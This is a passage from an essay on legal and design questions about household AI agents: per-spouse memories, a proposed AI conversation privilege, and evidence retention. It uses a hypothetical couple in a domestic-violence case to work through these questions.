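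A legislature would have to create either duty. When Feld wrote *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* for the LPE Project, no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, and he values the idea mainly as a model for legislation. Hartzog and Richards (2022) propose in *Legislating Data Loyalty* to combine a general duty with specific ones on collection, personalization, gatekeeping, persuasion and mediation. Shared family accounts would be a good subject for another specific rule.

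### Keeping two people's confidences

The most direct way to stop spouses from using the agent to pry into each other's affairs is to have it keep a separate memory for each spouse that the other cannot open. Richer couples once had a similar arrangement, in which the husband had a valet and the wife had a lady's maid. The provider would have to build the separate memories, the couple would have to set them up, and the agent would have to store each new fact in the right one.

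The savings account would go into Martin's memory and the appointment into Claire's. The recording is harder to place. Both of them were in the kitchen and already know what happened, but if Martin plays it, he learns that there is evidence against him. A sensible rule would let each of them save a copy but not delete the other's. Anything typed afterwards would stay with whoever typed it.

The agent also has to be careful how it refuses. If it normally tells Martin when Claire is busy but declines to discuss Thursday, he will guess that Thursday matters. It should give the same answer about every private day in her calendar, including the empty ones.

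The strongest objection to separate memories is that they would protect Martin's deception. But they would also protect Claire if the account were hers and she were saving to leave a violent husband. The agent would see much the same thing in either case, a spouse moving money without telling the other, and a wrong guess could trap her. It is safer for the agent to say nothing at home and leave the question to a divorce court, which can make both spouses disclose their finances and punish one who lies.

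Separate memories don't settle who sets the rules for the shared microphone. *Aretha*, by Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues at Oxford, addresses part of this problem. It presents a design for an assistant, also called Aretha, that monitors the data leaving a home's devices and talks to people about it. In one example, a user thinks it is normal for devices to send data to advertisers. Aretha asks whether that includes his weight, from his bathroom scales. He decides he would rather not share it, and Aretha offers to block the traffic. It raises the decision again later, because blocking can stop a device from working properly.

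Asking questions is a better way to learn someone's wishes than a page of settings, because the questions are about devices the person owns. The prototype had to run on Amazon's Alexa because free speech-recognition software was still experimental.

Aretha could not have determined what to tell Martin about Thursday. Its designers planned a later version that would let household members negotiate how a device behaves, instead of favouring the account owner. They also asked whether one person could inspect a device's logs without invading the privacy of everyone else recorded in them. Such an assistant would require makers to build it and families to negotiate its behaviour.

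Negotiation suits people who can safely disagree. If Claire is afraid of Martin, she may agree to let him see everything. One response is to make separate memories the default and let each spouse change only their own settings, in private. This would help a wife whose husband is merely nosy, but it would do much less for one whose husband stands over her while she changes the settings.

### The friend's assistant

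The holiday request should be the easiest, and a good maid would have known how to handle it. The agent can say that Claire is free after seven on Thursday. It needn't mention counselling or use its knowledge of Martin's savings to suggest a more expensive villa. If the couple haven't agreed a budget, it should pass only the question to them, as Patmore's maid took her news about the coach to her mistress.

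Balkin's proposal helps here because the friend's provider would have the same duties as the couple's. It could not use what it learned about Claire's Thursdays to sell her something. Aretha could block traffic to a company, a country or a whole industry, but that is too crude for this exchange, where sharing which evening is free is harmless but sharing why the other is busy could do harm.

A privilege would not restrict what the agent tells the friend, though a leak might affect a later court case. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, explain that people who share privileged information with a friend who betrays them have probably lost the privilege. But a lawyer who reveals a client's information without permission generally does not destroy the privilege, because only the client can give it up. By the same reasoning, a leak by Claire's agent should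 not end any protection she had.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025. *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* (Ward, 2025) describes the proposal as a response to the order that made OpenAI keep chats its users had deleted. In July he said on a podcast that people used ChatGPT as a therapist and took relationship problems to it (*Not covered under legal privilege*, Business Today, 2025). That September, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), he argued that conversations with AI need the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, and said OpenAI was lobbying for it. He allowed exceptions under which staff might review threats to someone's life or plans to harm others.

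Arizona came closest to trying the idea. A one-sentence bill, *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026), would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if a request to a human professional for the same advice would have been privileged. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get good medical or legal advice only if they can admit what they did wrong. He also wanted the courts to work out the details, because a part-time legislature could not keep up with AI. A House committee approved the bill 6–0 (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). It passed the House, but a Senate committee held it in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead in June.

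If Claire and Martin lived under such a law, the court could still see the bank statements, since showing an existing document to an adviser doesn't make it secret. It could probably also see the booking for Thursday, if it was relevant. The court would admit the recording, since it captured a quarrel and not a request for advice. But Claire's question about abuse might be privileged, and so might Martin's admission that he pushed her, since he made it while asking for the kind of help a therapist gives.

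The case for this privilege is weak under Wigmore's four conditions. Claire can hardly say that she asked her question in confidence if Martin can scroll up and read it, so the agent would first need to keep a separate memory for each of them. The provider's access is also a problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that hiding chats from a court is hard to justify while the company may use them for training or advertising.

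People already confide in AIs without a privilege, so they do not seem to need one to do so. But this reasoning may rule out too many privileges. Katz mentions a suggestion that people would keep consulting every kind of adviser even if the law abolished all privileges. If so, even lawyers would fail Wigmore's second condition.

Whether the public should want to encourage such conversations depends on whom people could talk to instead. Claire may have no one else to ask at midnight, but a company could also use the privilege to advertise its product as a confidential therapist and draw people away from human care. Under Wigmore's last condition, the case for protecting Claire's message is stronger than the case for protecting Martin's. His admission could be the clearest evidence of the shove, so excluding it would deprive the court of a great deal. Her question adds little to the recording,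 and the fear of having it read out in court might stop other frightened wives from asking.

Arizona's wording would have excluded few of the witnesses beaten wives needed. Ann Copley and the Prescotts' landlady testified about attacks and rages they had witnessed, and neither was giving the husband professional advice. Sir James Ashe was not seeking advice when he boasted to his servants. A privilege for everything an agent stores, by contrast, would exclude the kitchen recording, which is the closest thing Claire has to testimony from a maid who was in the room. Altman's exceptions would not help her, because they concern future harm and the shove is in the past. Any new privilege bill should therefore state explicitly that it does not cover what an agent sees and hears in the house.

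Katz's proposal to keep privileges only in criminal cases could handle the remaining problem of Martin's admission. A court could hear a confidential statement in a civil case, but prosecutors could not use the statement, or anything they found because of it, to convict the person who made it. Claire could rely on Martin's words to get a divorce, and he would not risk prison by asking for help with his temper. This fits the history well, since the wives who sued for cruelty wanted to get away from their husbands, and a church-court separation did not require a criminal conviction.

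The strongest objection to any AI privilege is that the law protects relationships, not functions. Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, even though they can do an accountant's sums. A court or licensing board can enforce the duties that lawyers and therapists owe, but an AI provider can rewrite its own privacy policy. It would also be odd to protect what Claire typed to an agent when the same words in a paper diary would not be privileged. If there were a privilege, Robbins expects that people would "launder" documents by passing them through an AI. He would instead have legislatures limit what providers may keep and use, and let judges read sensitive records in private and remove what a case does not need.

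Roth and Wexler reply that the existing lawyer's privilege already reaches some conversations with AI. It covers non-lawyers whom a client needs in order to get legal help, and the client may choose them. In one case it protected notes that a man had written in Farsi for his lawyer, even though his son-in-law sat in on the meeting as interpreter. If Claire used the agent to turn a year of messages into a timeline for her lawyer, she could argue that the agent did a similar job. She would have to prove that she needed it, not just that it was convenient. Robbins thinks the rule covers only helpers who work under the lawyer's direction, but the cases Roth and Wexler cite contradict this.

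Their approach requires judges willing to apply the old test, but no new statute. It would protect the timeline but not the kitchen recording. Legislatures and many state judges could go further. Even a new privilege would not block a valid search warrant, though it could limit what investigators may read afterwards.

### When does deletion become destruction?

Short retention periods appeal to people on both sides of the argument about privilege, because a court cannot order anyone to produce a record that no longer exists. Robbins wants them to be the default. Providers could adopt them immediately, legislatures could require them, and families could choose shorter ones.

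The timing decides whether deletion is restraint or destruction. Suppose the agent erases kitchen recordings after 30 days, so that the one from 3 March disappears on 2 April. Under the usual American duty to preserve evidence, the same deletion could be innocent or improper:

| What happened | How a court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| The couple chose 30 days in January, and neither expected a lawsuit before 2 April | Ordinary housekeeping |
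| Martin consulted a divorce lawyer on 20 March and left the setting alone | A failure to preserve evidence, although he deleted nothing himself |
| Martin cut the period to one day on the night of the shove | Destruction, if he did it because he feared a case |
| The provider deleted the recording on schedule, before any order or subpoena reached it | Ordinary housekeeping, since it was not a party |

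A fixed retention period that applies to everybody and was in place before the quarrel began is the easiest to defend. Caesar Hawkins's habit of throwing away old papers was of this kind.

The main objection to deleting records after 30 days is that victims of violence often take a long time to leave. Jane Prescott took years. An agent in her house would have held only the final month of records, which can make a pattern of violence look like a single bad evening. Deleting the earlier records would not have broken any rule, because she was not yet planning to sue.

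The best reply is to let either spouse freeze a recording before it expires. The frozen copy should be stored where neither of them can alter it, and the other spouse should not be notified, since a husband who saw that his wife had saved the recording from 3 March would know what she was thinking. The copy would stay sealed unless a court later decided to open it. The provider would have to build this feature, and the agent could mention it when Claire asks whether a shove counts as abuse.

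Storage in the home solves a different problem. If the agent runs on a device in the home, or in a sealed part of a data centre that the provider cannot read, then staff, hackers and the police can get nothing useful from the provider. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that information may still be readable once it leaves the sealed system for long-term memory, outside apps or human safety review. A household agent uses such things all day. The provider could also weaken the protection later. And if the provider cannot read conversations, its reviewers cannot notice that someone is in danger.

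For Claire, the bigger problem is that the box is in the house with Martin. He could unplug it, smash it or guess the password, and no company would hold a second copy. A court could still order the couple to produce the box's contents, but by then they might be gone. Local storage would suit this household only if each spouse's memory had its own key and Claire could keep a frozen copy somewhere else.
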